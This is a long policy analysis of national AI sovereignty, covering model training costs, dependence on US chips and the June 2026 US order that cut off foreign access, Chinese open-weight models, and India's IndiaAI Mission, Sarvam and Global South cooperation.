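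Malaysian Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted that chips American companies make in Malaysia may go only to the United States, but refused similar limits on Chinese and other investors (The Straits Times, *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms*, 2026). He told parliament that Malaysia had "no other choice" if it wanted to advance its semiconductor industry.

Hosting data centres still brings construction work, taxes and customers for the power company. In The Star's *Don't just host data centres, focus on 'made by Malaysia' AI* (2026), former Malaysian minister Khairy Jamaluddin asks how much of the value stays in the country. Control depends on other things, such as who owns the chips, who chooses the customers and who can switch the machines off. A government can test its control by asking what would still be running a week after its foreign suppliers stopped cooperating.

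### Three routes to a national model

A country can train a model from scratch, adapt an open-weight model or buy access to a foreign one. The costs below are order-of-magnitude estimates.

| Route | Cost | Capability | Control | Remaining dependence | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train from scratch | About 10 million dollars of compute for a mid-sized model, and several times that in all | Well behind the frontier | High: the country chooses the data and holds the weights | Chips | South Korea |
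| Adapt an open-weight model | Single-digit millions of dollars | Close to that of the original, and sometimes better in local languages | Medium: the country holds the weights but did not choose most of the data | Chips, and whoever releases the next version | Singapore |
| Buy access | Little at first, then a charge for each use | The frontier | Low | The developer and its government | United Kingdom |

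### What training from scratch costs

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for every token of text. Two of them are the multiplication and addition that the model performs to predict the next token, and the other four go into working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards. With *N* parameters and *D* tokens, the total number of operations *C* is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

At six operations per parameter per token, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 operations. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, training takes 1.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds, or about 4.2 million chip-hours. At 2 dollars per chip-hour, that costs about 8 million dollars. A cluster of 1,024 chips would need about 170 days. A frontier developer with 100,000 chips could in principle finish in under two days.

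The assumed speed looks optimistic. CNAS describes A.X K1, a model that a group led by SK Telecom trained under a South Korean government programme. It has 519 billion parameters but uses only 33 billion for each token, which is the figure to use in the formula. Training on about 10 trillion tokens therefore took about 2 × 10^24 operations. The team used 1,024 to 1,536 H200 chips for about 73 days, or 1.8 to 2.7 million chip-hours, which implies a speed of only 2 to 3 × 10^14 operations per second per chip. One likely reason is that a model of this design has to move a lot of data between chips, which leaves them idle some of the time. At this speed, the 100-billion-parameter model would cost 11 to 16 million dollars.

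The price of 2 dollars an hour is harder to check because rental prices vary with the contract and the chip. If a cluster of 100,000 chips costs 3 to 5 billion dollars, each chip costs 30,000 to 50,000 dollars, or about 0.90 to 1.40 dollars an hour over four years of constant use. Electricity at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour adds less than 20 cents an hour. Repairs, staff, interest and idle time add more, so 2 dollars is plausible for an owner who keeps the chips busy. A country renting during the current shortage may pay more. At 4 dollars an hour and the Korean speed, the bill would be 22 to 33 million dollars.

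Even that figure covers only one successful training run. Developers make many smaller runs to choose a design, and some large runs fail. They also pay to collect and clean data, and to train the finished model to follow instructions. A team of 100 people costing 100,000 dollars each would add 10 million dollars a year, more than the compute cost in the original estimate.

Serving users can soon cost more than training. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the Chinese company Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 chips to run Kimi K3, its large open-weight model. At 2 dollars per chip per hour, running 64 chips all year costs about 1.1 million dollars, and a service for a whole country would need many groups of this size. A 100-billion-parameter model needs fewer chips for each copy, but its costs also grow with the number of users.

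Frontier models cost far more to train. Woodward and Rogoyski cite outsiders' estimates of hundreds of millions of dollars for a 2026 frontier model and outsiders' projections of 1 to 3 billion dollars for late 2027. At 400 million dollars, a frontier model would cost about 50 times as much as the 8-million-dollar run, and its developer would also need access to a cluster worth billions.

Better training methods halve the compute needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months. If that continues, an $8 million model could be matched for about $1 million two years later. A middle-income country can therefore afford to build a model that matches older ones, but such a model loses its value quickly.

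CNAS finds that the models countries have trained from scratch all lag far behind the frontier, and that about two thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters. They can still be useful. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a model trained from scratch in Switzerland, to translate confidential documents, and it did this better than Meta's Llama Scout. Scout is itself some way behind the frontier, so the result shows only that a national model can be good enough for a particular job.

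### Adapting an open-weight model

Compute is a very small part of the cost of adapting a model. Training an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters on a further 100 billion tokens of local text would cost about 27,000 dollars in compute, by the same formula and at the original speed and price. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a national-language model costs single-digit millions of dollars in total, so nearly all the money must go on people, data and testing.

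Singapore's SEA-LION models are made for the languages of Southeast Asia, and their developers have built versions on Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. They could change the base model because they could reuse their own data and tests with a different one. A country that keeps its own data and tests can replace a supplier in months.

The new model also inherits the original developer's choices. The team usually can't inspect the original training data, and changing the tokeniser is difficult. A Chinese model may repeat Beijing's position on a disputed border unless someone trains it not to.

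"National model" can mean even less than this. Kazakhstan built its AlemLLM with direct technical support from the Chinese company 01.AI, reportedly on a proprietary Chinese base model. If so, Kazakhstan may depend on one foreign company for the next version, whereas Singapore can choose among providers.

### Buying access

Most countries can use a frontier model only by buying access, which is cheap for a small number of users. At the price used earlier for the tutoring service, 10 dollars per million tokens, serving 800,000 students would cost 8 million dollars a year. Serving tens of millions of students would cost hundreds of millions, and a government would then have good reason to run a cheaper model itself.

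The United Kingdom has strong researchers and a public supercomputer, but it relies on American companies for frontier models. Google DeepMind is based in London but has an American parent company. This dependence affected British users in June 2026.

On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), published three days later, says the legal authority for the order appears plausible but the facts are unclear. Anthropic could not quickly tell which users were foreign nationals, so it disabled both models for everyone. Companies that had built the models into their work had to stop in the middle of tasks. International access to the more widely used model returned on 1 July, with tighter safeguards.

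The interruption lasted less than three weeks, and users could turn to other models. It still changed the argument about foreign access, because the US government had cut off allies without warning or published criteria. A contract with the developer would not have helped, since the developer was obeying an order. Since the start of 2025, Britain has spent heavily on public compute, model testing and domestic companies, but Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that its remaining exposure is mainly diplomatic and that only an agreement with Washington could reduce it.

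### The dispute over AI sovereignty

Recent papers treat sovereignty as a matter of degree. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) defines it as the extent to which a nation independently controls its AI technologies. *Sovereign AI* (2025) divides it into data, compute, models and norms, and describes a trade-off between sovereignty and openness. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the phrase "strategic partial sovereignty". Hardly anyone in this debate proposes that a middle-income country should make everything itself, but people disagree about which layers are worth paying for.

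Critics say much of this effort is duplicated. The CNAS index covers projects in 67 countries, and 40% of those countries back only one project. Many plans lack clear funding and technical expertise, according to Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*. CSET adds that separate national systems may not work well together. The charge of duplication is strongest against general-purpose models that governments train largely on the same English web pages other developers use. It is much weaker against work on individual languages, since a model for Kazakh does not duplicate one for Luganda.

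Language coverage is therefore the easiest argument for national models to defend, but it mostly supports adapting existing models. To justify training one from scratch, a government needs another reason, such as wanting to know exactly what went into the model or to keep a team that could train another.

National models lag the frontier, which matters more for some tasks than for others. Much defensive cybersecurity work, such as sorting alerts and reviewing code, does not need the best model, but finding unknown flaws before an attacker does may well need it. A country with only a weaker model would then be at a disadvantage, because attackers can misuse frontier models through ordinary accounts or remove the safeguards from open-weight ones.

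The critics' best argument is that countries with national AI ecosystems still depend on American chips. Lawfare's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) points out that even when a partner country decides how to configure and govern an AI system, the chips, frontier models and cloud it runs on remain American or under American control. CNAS likewise concludes that a country that builds data centres to escape American cloud companies only moves its dependence to another layer. The November rule strengthens the critics' argument because it lets Washington restrict both who buys the chips and whom the buyer serves.

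Defenders can reply that these two kinds of dependence take effect at different speeds. A hosted model stops working as soon as access is cut off, but a country that can no longer buy chips can keep using the ones it has for years. It will fall behind, but its hospitals and tax office will not immediately lose their software. For this kind of security of supply, Woodward and Rogoyski recommend a domestic cluster that can run open-weight or licensed models for government and critical services. They estimate it would cost tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars, far less than competing at the frontier.

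American control of chips may also weaken. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that more efficient algorithms, poor enforcement and a growing grey market have already undermined it. This does little to help a government planning a public cluster, which can hardly rely on smuggled chips to run services such as health care.

The defenders' least tested claim is that a national AI ecosystem gives a country bargaining power. They can point to satellite navigation as a precedent. The United States kept the ability to deny GPS in a crisis, so Europe built Galileo despite being an ally, while Russia revived its own system and China built another. Together these systems cost tens of billions of dollars, which critics could cite as waste. In AI, the think tank CNAS now advises Washington to make access to American technology more predictable because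 other countries are looking for alternatives. Defenders hope the government will respond that way, but its November rule made access less predictable for Malaysia and the four other countries it named.

The rule also conflicts with the stronger reading of Jaishankar's "right", because the US government recognises no duty to supply other countries' ecosystems. It treats access to chips as a permission it can grant, limit or withdraw.

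### Chinese open-weight models as a fallback

For governments worried about losing access to American models, the obvious alternative is downloadable Chinese models. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* predicts that the June order will push countries toward them. So far, few national projects have used Chinese models. Of the 25 projects that disclose their base model, 14 used Meta's Llama. Chinese models, largely absent before 2025, appear in six countries, with Qwen used in Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates.

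The quality of these models makes the option more attractive than it was a year or two ago. Kimi K3, released in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters, is a capable general-purpose system, but it remains weaker than the best closed models in some areas. When British and American government testers gave it 41 recent flaws in browser software to exploit, it never gained full control of the program, while the best closed models did so about 20 times on average.

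CEPA, another Washington think tank, argues that no country can suddenly ban the use of an open model. That is true of a copy already on a government's own computers, since nobody can delete it from abroad, but less true when the government relies on outside services such as cloud hosting. Reports in July that Washington was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models led Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others to publish a joint statement defending open weights. Under such restrictions, an American cloud company might have to stop hosting a Chinese model even if it remained available elsewhere.

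Beijing could also decide to keep its companies' next models closed. A country would still have its existing version, but that version would become outdated as quickly as one it had trained itself. Relying on free Chinese models therefore protects a government against a sudden American order but does not entitle it to future Chinese releases.

A government that downloads Kimi K3 to avoid American control still needs at least 64 powerful chips to run it, and outside China these will usually be American. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to store the weights themselves and own enough chips to run them, rather than rely on a download site or a hosted service. To follow this advice, a government-owned company in Malaysia would now have to ask Washington for a licence to import the chips.

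## India's own AI ecosystem as a test case

India largely practises what Jaishankar recommends, though on a modest scale. It has trained its own models, pays for Indian developers' compute, and collects data in languages that foreign companies neglect. But its chips come from abroad, and most Indians who use a chatbot use an American one.

The main government programme is the IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024 with a budget of ₹10,372 crore over five years. A crore is ten million, so at about 90 rupees to the dollar this is roughly 1.15 billion dollars, near the low end of the projections for a single frontier model in late 2027. The government gave the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament, this division of the money in December 2024:

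| Part of the mission | ₹ crore | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 4,563 | 44% |
| Innovation centre, which supports Indian models | 1,971 | 19% |
| Finance for startups | 1,943 | 19% |
| Skills | 883 | 9% |
| Applications | 689 | 7% |
| Datasets | 200 | 2% |
| Safe and trusted AI | 20 | 0.2% |
| Administration and contingencies | 103 | 1% |

### How the state buys compute

The government buys hardly any GPUs itself. It asks companies to bid a price per GPU-hour, and the lowest bid for each type of chip sets the rate. Approved companies then buy, house and run the chips. Startups, researchers, universities and public bodies apply for time through an online portal, and the government pays part of the bill.

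The lowest GPU bids averaged nearly ₹115 (about $1.28) an hour over the first three rounds (Business Standard, *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms*, 2026). The mission covers up to 40% of an eligible user's costs, as the government's e-governance division announced at the start (NeGD, 2025). At 40%, a user would pay about ₹69, close to the going rate of ₹65 given by Singh (2026) in *India's AI compute race*. Companies pay nothing if they are training foundation models, which are general-purpose models that others build applications on (Outlook Business, *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*).

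The government is due to receive a 1 to 2% stake in Sarvam, the best-known Indian model developer, in return for subsidised compute, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*. The stake would be worth 15 to 30 million dollars at the company's valuation of 1.5 billion dollars.

The providers earn little margin at $1.28 an hour, because a new chip alone can cost them about that much per hour. They therefore need other customers, and in October 2026 officials told Business Standard that the government would encourage the providers to sell compute at commercial rates to anyone in the world.

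The government is also changing the terms for the next 10,000 GPUs. Until now, providers have carried the risk that their chips would go unused. In this round, the government will buy five years of GPU time in advance and allocate it as applications arrive, so it would lose money if the chips sat idle or became outdated. Buying every hour at ₹115 would cost about ₹5,000 crore, nearly half the mission's total budget.

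### What the mission has spent and delivered

The mission has spent far more slowly than planned. *India AI Mission* (2026), from the Takshashila Institution, a think tank in Bengaluru, puts actual spending in 2024–25 at ₹19 crore. The government budgeted ₹2,000 crore for 2025–26, later cut that estimate to ₹800 crore, and budgeted ₹1,000 crore for 2026–27. Even if the mission spends all of that, it will have used about 18% of its total budget in three of its five years, and would need to spend about ₹4,300 crore in each of the other two.

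The number of GPUs has grown much faster. The original target was 10,000, and the IT ministry now counts more than 38,000, but that includes chips that companies have committed to supply. Outlook Business reported that when the total stood at 34,333, only about 17,374 were installed and working.

In August 2026 Jitin Prasada, a junior IT minister, told the Lok Sabha that the government had approved 237 projects for subsidised compute and sanctioned 9.3 million GPU-hours (ANI, *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects*, 2026). At the average price, those hours would cost about ₹107 crore, less than a tenth of the subsidy the mission has committed, so the GPU-hour total probably leaves out the large allocations to model developers.

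Those developers receive most of the support. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan's *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?* cites an analysis by the news site ThePrint of 304 approvals on the compute portal up to 8 October 2026. Sixteen approvals for foundation-model builders accounted for ₹1,058 crore of the ₹1,275 crore committed, or 83%. Government departments and state-owned companies accounted for 12.5%, and researchers, students and fellows for 0.8%. That leaves less than 4% for everyone else, including the ordinary startups that the government often cites as beneficiaries.

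A senior official told Business Standard that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now". The full ₹1,275 crore would buy about 110 million GPU-hours at the average price, which 38,000 chips could supply in four months. Yet in the same month founders complained of waiting three or four months for GPUs, according to Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026).

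Both complaints can be true, because the founders wanted their own chips or guaranteed capacity for a product, and the public pool is a poor substitute. One consultant told Singh that leases end after seven days, which is risky for a company in the middle of a training run. Omprakash Subbarao, who heads a research company at the Indian Institute of Science, said that many of the available GPUs are better suited to running models than to training large ones. He also wants reliability guarantees, because the state's earlier AI supercomputer had outages.

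Prasada's reply listed other results, including 62 prototypes from competitions and 20 AI systems in use at public institutions. The government has ordered a machine of about 1.1 exaflops for its own data centre in Delhi. If that figure is measured at the numerical precision normally used for AI, the machine will match roughly 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. It will be much smaller than the rented pool, but the state will control it directly.

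### The models

The mission supports 20 models from 12 developers, who keep the intellectual property. Releases so far include a speech model from Gnani, a video generator from Avataar and small scientific and general models from ZenteiQ and Soket. The largest models come from Sarvam, which introduced two at the AI Impact Summit in February 2026.

Sarvam 105B has 106 billion parameters and uses about 10 billion of them for each token. Sarvam 30B has 32 billion and uses 2.4 billion. According to Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B*, the company trained both from scratch in India on the mission's GPUs, using 12 trillion tokens for the larger model and 16 trillion for the smaller. By the usual formula, the main training run for the 105B model took about 7 × 10^23 operations, roughly a third of what South Korea used for A.X K1. Anyone may download, change and sell the models under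 the Apache 2.0 licence, though Sarvam has not published its training data.

Training from scratch was a step forward for Sarvam, whose previous model was adapted from one by the French company Mistral. The first three rows below are Sarvam's own results. The last comes from *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently.

| Test | Sarvam 105B | GLM-4.5-Air (China) | gpt-oss-120b (US) |
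|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 81.7 | 81.4 | 80.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 78.7 | 75.0 | 80.1 |
| Repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 45.0 | 57.6 | 50.6 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 18 | 23 | 33 |

All three models are about the same size. By Sarvam's figures, its model matches the others on exam-style questions and trails them on software repair. It scores clearly below both on the independent index, which combines several tests. On difficult command-line tasks, Artificial Analysis measured 1.5% for Sarvam's model and 20.5% for the Chinese model. Sarvam's model also tended to answer incorrectly rather than decline to answer, and scored −60 on a test that penalises wrong answers. It did better than the Chinese model on one group of multi-step tasks that require tools.

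Both foreign models date from the summer of 2025, so the gap to the frontier in late 2026 is much wider than the table shows. *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (Business Standard, 2026) cites an official who said that some Indian models had reached up to 80% of the capacity of leading frontier models. The official did not name a test, and the percentage means little without one. Nearly every recent model scores above 80% of the best result on an easy exam, but Sarvam scored less than a tenth of what a mid-sized foreign model did on the command-line tasks.

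Sarvam's claim to lead is stronger in Indian languages, but the evidence comes from a test it designed. Its researchers wrote 110 questions in English and translated them into the 22 languages listed in India's constitution, in both native script and the Latin letters many Indians use in text messages. Google's Gemini 3 then compared pairs of answers for fluency, correct language and script, usefulness and length. The 105B model won 90% of comparisons on average, and 84% in science, mathematics and coding.

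Including Latin script was sensible because many people type that way. But translated English questions don't test whether a model can answer questions about land records in Bihar, and an AI judge may be weak in Santali or Manipuri. The judge was also an American model, as was Claude, which produced the reference answers. The result is good evidence that Sarvam writes Indian languages more fluently than similar models, but weaker evidence that its answers are more often right.

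Sarvam's best selling point may be its low cost. Its tokeniser splits Indian languages into fewer pieces, and its 30B model does little computation per token. The company says that together these let a chip serve up to ten times as much Indian-language text as it could with a comparable Qwen model. A saving of that size would matter more to the Telugu-speaking student described earlier than a slightly higher benchmark score.

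BharatGen is a publicly funded consortium of universities led by the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Bombay. Its first text model, Param-1, had 2.9 billion parameters, and the team trained it from scratch on English and Hindi. The larger Param2, released at the February summit, has 17 billion parameters and covers the 22 languages listed in India's constitution. The consortium also builds models that process speech and read documents. Its models are too small to compete with foreign frontier models in general ability, but a ministry can run them cheaply on its own computers.

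Sarvam intended to release a trillion-parameter model within six months, according to 凤凰网's *印度芯片补贴升级2.0，AI野心遭遇百种方言考验* (2026), a Chinese report from August. The model would be little more than a third the size of Kimi K3. Training it would test whether Sarvam can handle a much larger training run, but size alone would not put the model at the frontier.

### Bhashini and AIKosh

Bhashini, which the government launched in 2022, provides translation and speech tools that other services can build on. If, for example, a farmer asks a question aloud in Marathi, one model turns the speech into text, a second translates it into English, and an English-language system finds an answer. The translation model then translates the answer into Marathi, and another model turns it into speech.

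This arrangement lets a government office add a language without replacing its software, but errors build up. If speech recognition and the two translations are each right 95% of the time, all three are right only about 86% of the time. That is one reason to train models that take in speech and answer directly in the same language.

Bhashini has also paid for new data. AI4Bharat, a research group at IIT Madras, sent teams to 145 districts to record speech for its IndicVoices collection. By 2024 the group had more than 7,000 hours of mostly unscripted speech from about 16,000 people in 22 languages, though it had transcribed less than a quarter of it. Developers cannot get this material by scraping the web, because many of the speakers seldom write in their language online.

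AIKosh, part of the IndiaAI Mission, is a national catalogue where developers can download datasets and models, including Sarvam's. By early 2026 it listed several thousand datasets and more than 250 models. These counts are a poor measure of its value, because a short table of rainfall figures and a thousand hours of transcribed speech each count as one dataset.

Publishing the data lets foreign companies use it to improve their own models in Indian languages. This helps the people who speak those languages, but it also weakens the main advantage of Indian developers. India's aim of closing the divide in access therefore conflicts with its aim of helping Indian companies win customers, and a government that puts the second aim first may prefer to restrict the data.

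### Chips, clouds and chatbots

Nvidia made at least 77% of the 18,693 GPUs in the mission's first round. Business Standard's *From Reliance to Sarvam, Nvidia sits at the heart of India's AI* (2026) describes an even larger role in the private sector. Yotta, an Indian cloud company, plans to spend more than 2 billion dollars on over 20,000 Nvidia chips, which is more than the government's budget for the whole mission. Nvidia will run its own cloud service inside the cluster. It also agreed to supply chips for a one-gigawatt data centre belonging to Reliance, India's largest private company. In August 2026 Nvidia, Sarvam's main chip supplier, bought a share in the company, which many Indians regard as their national champion.

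To build a chip industry, India has approved 12 projects worth ₹1.64 lakh crore (about $18 billion), and in August it opened a second fund of $13.4 billion. The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, hopes for self-sufficiency in about six years. But the approved plants mostly package chips or make older types for products such as cars and appliances. None can make advanced GPUs, which require machines from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States.

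American cloud companies are building much of the capacity. In the last three months of 2025, Google announced $15 billion for an AI hub in Visakhapatnam, Microsoft $17.5 billion for cloud and AI, and Amazon $35 billion by 2030 across all its Indian businesses. The total is nearly 60 times the budget of the IndiaAI Mission, although Amazon's share includes warehouses and deliveries. In its February 2026 budget, the government encouraged such investment by offering foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 if they serve customers worldwide from Indian data centres.

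OpenAI reported 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in India in February 2026, more than in any other country except the United States. It charges less than $5 a month there, according to 凤凰网, and had earlier given Indians a paid plan free for a year. Google gave customers of Reliance's mobile network its own paid plan free for 18 months. These offers narrow the divide in access, but they mean Sarvam has to compete with better-known products that are free to the user. The American companies also learn a great deal about how Indians use AI.

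### Agreements with the United States

India has sought a secure supply of chips by moving closer to Washington. A rule that the Biden administration published in January 2025 would have limited India to roughly 50,000 advanced GPUs over two years, with exceptions for approved companies. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, before it took effect, and India had no say in either decision.

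In a February 2026 joint statement on an interim trade agreement, India and the United States agreed to increase trade in technology products, including GPUs and other data-centre equipment. During the AI summit later that month, India also joined Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on supply chains for minerals, chips and AI infrastructure. Neither commitment obliges the United States to grant an export licence. They are valuable because they make India look like a partner when American officials decide which countries to restrict.

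India may already have benefited, since it is not one of the five countries named in the American chip rule of November. But the worldwide part of the rule still affects any Indian data centre that rents a large number of chips to companies based in China. So although the government plans to let the mission's providers sell compute to anyone in the world, in practice this excludes large sales to Chinese companies, one of the biggest groups of potential customers.

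### The argument over strategy

Vivek Raghavan, a co-founder of Sarvam, argues that India must build its own models. He warned in Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026) that relying on foreign ones could turn the country into a "digital colony". Hari Balaji of the consultancy EY, who also favours domestic models, told Singh that the government should give subsidised GPUs to only a few deserving groups because the returns to scale are so large. Judging by A.X K1 and Sarvam 105B, a country can reach a respectable standard by concentrating its compute, but it would need many times the mission's budget to match the frontier.

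Nandan Nilekani, who led the creation of India's digital identity system, has long held the opposite view. He argued in 2024 that India should leave the largest models to Silicon Valley, use them to generate training data, and quickly build small models for Indian needs. The finance ministry's Economic Survey of January 2026 also favoured small models for particular tasks. Demand for public compute supports this approach too. More than 60% of the startups asking for it want to use it to run models, according to a consultant quoted by Singh, and only a small group trains large ones.

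Nilekani's plan depends on access to large foreign models, and the American order of June 2026 showed that access can end overnight. Open-weight models reduce that risk, and Sarvam itself turned to them in November.

That month Sarvam opened Token Factory, a service that runs several models on computers in India. Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Sells Access To Chinese AI Models; Triggers Online Backlash* (2026) reports that customers can choose Sarvam's own model or Chinese ones from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI. Critics asked why a company that had received public compute to make India independent was selling Chinese products. The government denied any misuse of its support, and Sarvam said the service ran on GPUs it had bought with private money, according to Amar Ujala's *सर्वम एआई पर चीनी मॉडल का विवाद* (2026).

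The critics have a point about the company's image, but the service increases India's independence, since the models run in Indian data centres and customers' data need not leave the country. A more uncomfortable inference is that Sarvam's own models are not good enough for most customers, since it would otherwise have little reason to offer the Chinese ones.

Officials told Business Standard in November that the government might ask critical departments to avoid foreign frontier models completely. The reason is clear for a hosted American service, which could be withdrawn. A foreign open-weight model on an isolated defence network cannot be withdrawn, so a ban would have to rest on the fear of hidden flaws in its training. It would leave departments with weaker tools and, for now, an Indian model that often produces an answer when it lacks the information.

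A third group objects to how the mission spends its money. In *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (2026), Nishant Sahdev argues that the government should spend less on compute, which the industry is making cheaper anyway, and more on Indian-language data, which nobody else will collect. Subbarao makes a similar point to Singh, saying that "50,000 H100s will not save you" if there is too little Indian text to train on.

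The budget supports them. It allots 23 rupees to compute for every rupee to datasets, although Bhashini's separate funding makes the real ratio less extreme. Sahdev is less convincing about prices. The compute needed for a given ability keeps falling, but the price of a GPU-hour does not always fall too. Nvidia's chief executive said in February 2026 that customers were using every six-year-old chip in the cloud and that prices were rising. Sahdev also objects that the government is buying chips that will soon be scrap. In the early rounds the providers bore that loss, so his objection applies better to the new five-year purchases.

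Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan think it is a mistake to choose a few champions. They want conditions in which many companies can try and fail, including ones that make chips, security products and tools for running models. They point out that India has no mature security standard for companies that run models for others, even though banks and other regulated firms send them sensitive data. The government could write one without adding GPUs.

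The camps disagree less about data than about compute. Speech recordings and digitised records would help a national frontier model, a small model for farmers or an adapted Chinese model. They are also cheap compared with GPUs, so the case for moving some of the mission's unspent money into them holds whichever camp is right about the other questions.

### Where India has a choice

The table shows what would keep running in India if American suppliers stopped cooperating.

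| Layer | After a week | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Installed GPUs still work | Failed chips are hard to replace, and new ones have to come from China or the grey market |
| Data centres and cloud | Indian providers carry on, while services on American clouds may stop | The buildings and power supply remain, with ageing equipment |
| Data | No change | No change |
| Models | Indian and downloaded foreign models still run, while ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude stop | Indian models fall further behind, unless developers can build on new open-weight ones |
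| Applications | Those built on American services stop or switch | Most have moved to weaker models |
| Rules | No change | No change |

India has real choice over its data, its rules and most of its applications. It has some choice over models, because it can train a mid-sized one, adapt a foreign one or host several side by side if it accepts lower performance. It has almost no choice over advanced chips, where its best option is to stay on good terms with the country that controls the supply. Jaishankar spoke of developing "models and deployment strategies", which are areas where India can act.

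A complete cut-off is unlikely, partly because it would also hurt American companies, which would lose one of their largest groups of users and tens of billions of dollars of planned investment. India can use this when it negotiates over chips, prices or where companies keep data. Its bargaining power comes more from its 1.4 billion potential customers than from Sarvam's models, and few of the countries Jaishankar was addressing have a comparable market.

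## How cooperation among Global South countries would work

Most developing countries could not pay for an IndiaAI Mission of their own. Jaishankar proposed that Global South countries instead share the tools they develop, but he left the details open.

### What countries could share

Models and data are the easiest things to share because copying them costs almost nothing. A ministry in Nairobi can download Sarvam's weights without asking for permission. It would still need chips to run the model and engineers to adapt it, and a model built for Indian languages would probably write poor Swahili. Kenya might get more use out of AI4Bharat's methods, such as how its teams find speakers, get them to talk naturally and transcribe the recordings.

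It makes sense for countries that share a language to pool their recordings of it. India shares Bengali with Bangladesh, Nepali with Nepal, and Tamil with Sri Lanka, Malaysia and Singapore. Kenya and Tanzania could build one Swahili collection instead of two. If adapting a model to a language costs $5 million, four countries could split the cost and pay $1.25 million each, although each would still have to run the model.

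Computing time is harder to share, because each hour can go to only one user. If India lent other countries 5% of the 38,000 GPUs its mission counts, they would get 1,900 chips, or about 16.6 million GPU-hours a year, worth about $21 million at the mission's average price. Indian officials complain of too few users, so Indian startups might not need the time, but the government would have to pay the providers for it.

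The US chip rule of November would also limit the choice of partners. China, Russia and Iran are all under a US arms embargo, so India could lend a large computing cluster to Ghana much more easily than to any of them.

India could train officials from other countries through its Indian Technical and Economic Cooperation programme, which has brought foreign officials to India for short courses since 1964. Adding courses on buying, testing and running AI systems would cost little. Many governments first need someone who can tell whether a supplier's product works, and a few weeks of training could help with that, though it would not be enough to teach an official to develop models.

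A government can reuse some of the work another country has put into a public-service application. If it copies an Indian crop-advice service, for example, it can keep the software, telephone menus and tests. It has to replace the advice, because soils, pests, prices and subsidies differ, and it needs speech models for its own languages. Countries with similar crops and laws would save the most work.

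Countries can cooperate in these ways without a treaty. Developers can publish models and datasets in an online catalogue such as AIKosh, and anyone the licence permits can use them. Governments need agreements mainly for resources that cost money each time someone uses them, such as compute, teachers and engineers. They can make these agreements directly with one another, through a UN fund or through a group of countries.

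### Two New Delhi declarations

Governments issued two texts in 2026 that people call the New Delhi Declaration. One came out of the AI Impact Summit in February. The leaders of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, adopted the other on 12 September. The formal title of the February text is "AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi", according to the Embassy of India in Belgrade, but press reports such as *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) shortened it.

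| | Summit declaration | BRICS declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 90 countries, the EU and the UN's International Fund for Agricultural Development | The ten BRICS countries: Brazil, Russia, India, China, South Africa, Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates |
| Subject | AI | World politics and economics, with AI in several passages |
| Money for AI | None | No dedicated fund reported |
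| Institutions for AI | Voluntary platforms without a budget | Existing BRICS bodies that deal with AI among other things |
| Legal force | None | None |

The part of the Summit declaration most relevant to sharing between countries is the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, a framework for promoting access to basic AI resources and supporting local innovation (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). The Global AI Impact Commons is meant to help countries copy uses of AI that have worked elsewhere, and a network of scientific institutions would pool research capacity. There are also guiding principles for retraining workers and for energy-efficient AI.

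The text describes every one of these as voluntary, non-binding or simply a reference. The endorsers mostly "take note" of them, a phrase the UN General Assembly has formally defined as expressing neither approval nor disapproval. So a government could endorse the declaration and do nothing without breaking any promise in it.

This weak wording probably explains the long list of endorsers, which includes the United States and China, Russia and Ukraine, and Israel and Iran. But only 12 of the 54 countries in Africa, where the need is greatest, endorsed the declaration, compared with all 27 members of the EU. Nigeria and South Africa did not endorse it, nor did Malaysia. Their absence does not prove that they object, since several governments endorsed it late, but India has yet to gather much of the Global South behind its own text.

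The summit attracted large sums for India. Nolan's headline refers to a 200-billion-dollar boost, while EnterpriseAM, a business news service, reports pledges of 250 billion dollars for AI infrastructure in India and 20 billion more for advanced technology. EnterpriseAM sees the summit's emphasis on wider access to compute as a roadmap for developing countries to build their own technology. But the pledges are for data centres in India, and other countries would benefit only if they could buy or borrow capacity from those centres.

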